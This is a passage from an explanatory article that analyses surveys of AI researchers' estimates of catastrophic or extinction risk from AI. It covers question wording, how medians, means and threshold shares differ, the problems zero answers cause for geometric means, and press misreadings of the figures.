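Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, but expect quantitative training and knowledge of the subject to reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities, although the experiment might suggest that their greater practice with unlikely events would lead to lower ones. This is only partly reassuring, because these respondents may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried. The low answers aren't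 necessarily more accurate, either. Citing the chance of dying by lightning could lower an estimate, just as a scale from 0 to 100 could raise it. Running the same experiment on AI researchers would at least show how large the effect is among them.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. Its announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no probability of extinction. It also describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

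Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If that is also true of ESPAI's respondents, many of them may have formed their estimates on the spot, and such estimates are likely to be more sensitive to wording than settled opinions.

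In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two questions are too different to measure the size of any shift. Support for a slowdown also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because one person may want a slowdown at a 2% risk while another opposes it at 20%.

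## Shares of people, medians and means

The NLP Community Metasurvey's 36% has the same limitation as the figure for support for a slowdown. It is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, and none of them gave a probability. Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether they found it "plausible" that, before the century ends, the decisions of AI or machine learning systems could lead to a disaster as bad as "an all-out nuclear war" or worse.

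Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The scale had no neutral point, and respondents were instructed to choose a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. The 36% combines full and weak agreement, so it includes some people who were almost undecided. It leaves out those who called the question ill-posed, said they knew too little or declined to answer. They made up fewer than a fifth of respondents on every question.

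### What people were agreeing to

"Plausible" is the vaguest word in the statement. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may take it to mean "possible" and others "likely", and that the difference is large when the subject is a global catastrophe. A researcher who put the chance at 1% might agree with the statement while another who put it at 20% disagreed.

Respondents also interpreted the phrase about decisions made by AI differently, so they were judging quite different events. Some commented that AI systems do not make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and the uses. Some thought it ridiculous that AI could cause a nuclear war, since nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others pictured an AI system that only supplied a minor warning signal, and thought an error in that signal could be catastrophic at a tense moment between states.

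A catastrophe comparable to nuclear war is severe, but less severe than extinction. Humanity might recover from such a war, so a respondent could agree with the statement and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at zero. The statement therefore includes less severe outcomes that ESPAI's direct questions exclude. However, it is narrower than the general version because it stops at the end of the century and arguably excludes harm from people who use AI as a weapon.

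Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates the share who are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is reasonable for negative impacts in general, but it doesn't mean that more than 36% found a catastrophe on this scale plausible. The figure could also overestimate serious concern about catastrophe, because some answers were weak and "plausible" is a loose term.

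### Who agreed

Among women, 46% agreed, as did 53% of people who considered themselves an underrepresented minority in the field. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because past technology has harmed them disproportionately. Only 81 women took part, so the 46% has a margin of error of about 11 points. In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The two results are compatible, because a person can find a catastrophe plausible without giving it a high probability. The surveys also reached different populations.

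Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tended to occur together. Agreement with the catastrophe statement appeared in a cluster of gloomy views about the field, such as that most NLP research has dubious scientific value, but was not among the main items in a separate cluster about rapid progress towards general AI. Each cluster explains only about 5% of the variation in answers, so the pattern is weak. Still, it suggests that some of the 36% were worried about unreliable AI rather than extremely capable AI.

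Many of the respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world. People who held both views made up 23% of all respondents. Among those who expected a good effect, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who held both views either did not take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the possible benefits outweighed the risk. Another possible explanation is that the two questions were about different things, since someone could approve of research on language and still fear an AI system in a military command centre.

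The result did not surprise the field. Respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average prediction was 37%.

### Why 36% and 5% are not comparable

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. All of them will agree with the statement that a catastrophe is plausible if they count a 2% chance as plausible, but none will if they reserve the word for chances above 10%. We can therefore learn little about their probabilities from the share who agree unless we also know what each person counts as plausible, which the survey did not measure.

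The 36% therefore doesn't indicate seven times as much concern as ESPAI's 5%. It is closer in kind to a threshold share, the percentage of people whose answer is at or above a set level. On the 100-year version of ESPAI's question, 41% of respondents answered 10% or more. The 36% and the 41% are both shares of people, but the two surveys asked different people about different events, so these figures don't show that "plausible" meant roughly 10% to NLP researchers.

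### One set of answers, several summaries

Even when everyone gives a probability, the choice of summary statistic can greatly change the result. The first row below shows ten invented answers, and the second shows the same answers with both fives changed to tens.

| Answers | Median | Mean | 10% or more | More than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 5% | 16.3% | 4 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
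| Both fives become tens | 10% | 17.3% | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

When two people in the middle move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only one point.

The first row resembles the real answers to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with 47% of people answering 10% or more. The real answers also cluster on round numbers. Since the median was 5%, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, which leaves at most about 3% who answered between 5% and 10%.

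This clustering explains how the median could be 10% on the loss-of-control version. In that version, 51% of people answered 10% or more, so the middle answer was 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double the median. If ten of the 661 people who saw the loss-of-control version had answered 5% instead of 10%, its median would have been below 10%. The wording probably did raise people's answers, since the mean was also higher, but only by about a fifth.

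The median can also stay the same when answers change. On the allocation question, the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the median was 5% in both years.

Because answers cluster, it also matters whether a threshold includes the number itself. In the second row of the table, six people answered 10% or more but only three answered more than 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same ESPAI results both ways. Their main text gives the share of people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance as 41% to 51%, but a chart in their appendix labels it "10% or higher". The chart's label must be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% on the loss-of-control version, its median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%.

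### The case for each summary

The median's main advantage is that extreme or careless answers have little effect on it. ESPAI did receive careless answers. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities for an AI milestone that fell as the deadline moved later, even though a later deadline can't make a milestone less likely. Grace and colleagues could remove those answers, but on the extinction questions they could remove only two, which were below 0 or above 100. An answer of 50 that meant "no idea" would have stayed in the data, but it would have affected the median no more than an answer of 11.

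The disadvantage is that the median is equally insensitive to high answers that are sincere. In the first row of the table, the people who answered 20, 40 and 80 could all have answered 100 without changing the median.

Medians for separate outcomes can't be added together either. Among academics in 2023, the medians on the allocation question, from best outcome to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, but that doesn't mean the median for the two bad outcomes combined was 20%. For example, if five people were each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome would be 0%, while the mean would be 20%.

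The mean reflects the worried minority's answers. It is also the overall chance of catastrophe that someone would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's probability. The ten answers in the first row add up to 163, so their mean is 16.3%. This makes the mean a sensible choice for a reader who has no reason to trust one respondent more than another. But the single answer of 80 supplies almost half of the total, so if that person misread the question, almost half of the 16.3% is a mistake.

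Showing the full distribution avoids having to choose between shares, medians and means. AI Impacts published a chart of the 2022 allocation answers with a column for every respondent, next to a similar chart for 2016. The charts show that the most worried group grew even though the median stayed the same.

Where there is no room for a chart, a good substitute is the share of respondents whose estimates reached each of several thresholds. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. Such shares also make it easier to compare groups. Among people who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years, 48% gave at least a 5% chance, only about ten points below the figure for all respondents. Their median must have been below 5%, which on its own might exaggerate how sceptical they were.

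### Averages that fail when people answer zero

Forecasters sometimes combine probabilities with a geometric mean, which multiplies all *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root. Another method is to average the log-odds of each probability *p*, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability. Both methods treat the step from 0.1% to 1% as large, which suits small risks.

Neither the geometric mean nor the average of log-odds works when people answer zero. A single zero makes the product zero, so the geometric mean of the ten answers is 0% even though one person answered 80%. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so averaging the log-odds also gives 0%. If another person answers 100%, whose log-odds are plus infinity, the average log-odds is undefined.

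If an analyst replaces the zeros with a small number, the choice of number largely determines the geometric mean. Replacing the two zeros with 1% gives the ten answers a geometric mean of 5.6%. Replacing them with 0.01% gives 2.2%, and replacing them with one in a million gives 0.9%.

In the 2022 ESPAI, a quarter of the respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 0%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says it would not be surprising if many answers of 0% and 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Grace adds, correctly, that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. It would be decisive for a geometric mean, which is zero if any answer is 0%.

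### Misreadings in print

The 5% median for an extremely bad outcome means that about half of the respondents gave that outcome a probability of 5% or more. AI Impacts has warned readers not to take it to mean that about 5% of researchers expect such an outcome, a mistake Astral Codex Ten made about the 2016 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains the median correctly, though it is hostile to the survey. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) also correctly reported that a majority gave at least 5%. But it tied the risk to AI becoming smarter than humans, whereas the direct questions were about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems".

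Other outlets reported the median as a mean. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrote that the "mean prediction" was 5% for both the general question and the 100-year version. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% the "average estimate". Most readers will assume that "average" refers to the mean, although statisticians sometimes use it for a median, and will conclude that the mean was about a third of its actual value. IT Brew also described the outcome only as human extinction, although the question included disempowerment.

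Press coverage also made the Metasurvey's result more dramatic. The headline of Felton (2022), *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, omits "plausible" and describes authors in computational linguistics as AI researchers in general. The article includes the word but describes the finding as a belief that AI "could lead to humanity's destruction", which goes well beyond a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war.

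A more serious error would be to say that half of AI researchers expect AI to kill everyone. The claim that spread widely was that half of them see a 10% chance of this, which leaves a 90% chance that it won't happen. Sundin disputed the widespread claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and accused the technology critic Tristan Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others, of making untrue claims.

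The 10% claim has some basis in ESPAI 2022, where the median for loss of control was 10%. But only 162 people answered that question, and it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The idea that half expect doom conflicts with the data. The highest mean for any direct question in 2022 or 2023 was 20.5%. If half the respondents had thought catastrophe at least as likely as not, the mean would have been at least 25%, even if everyone else had answered zero.
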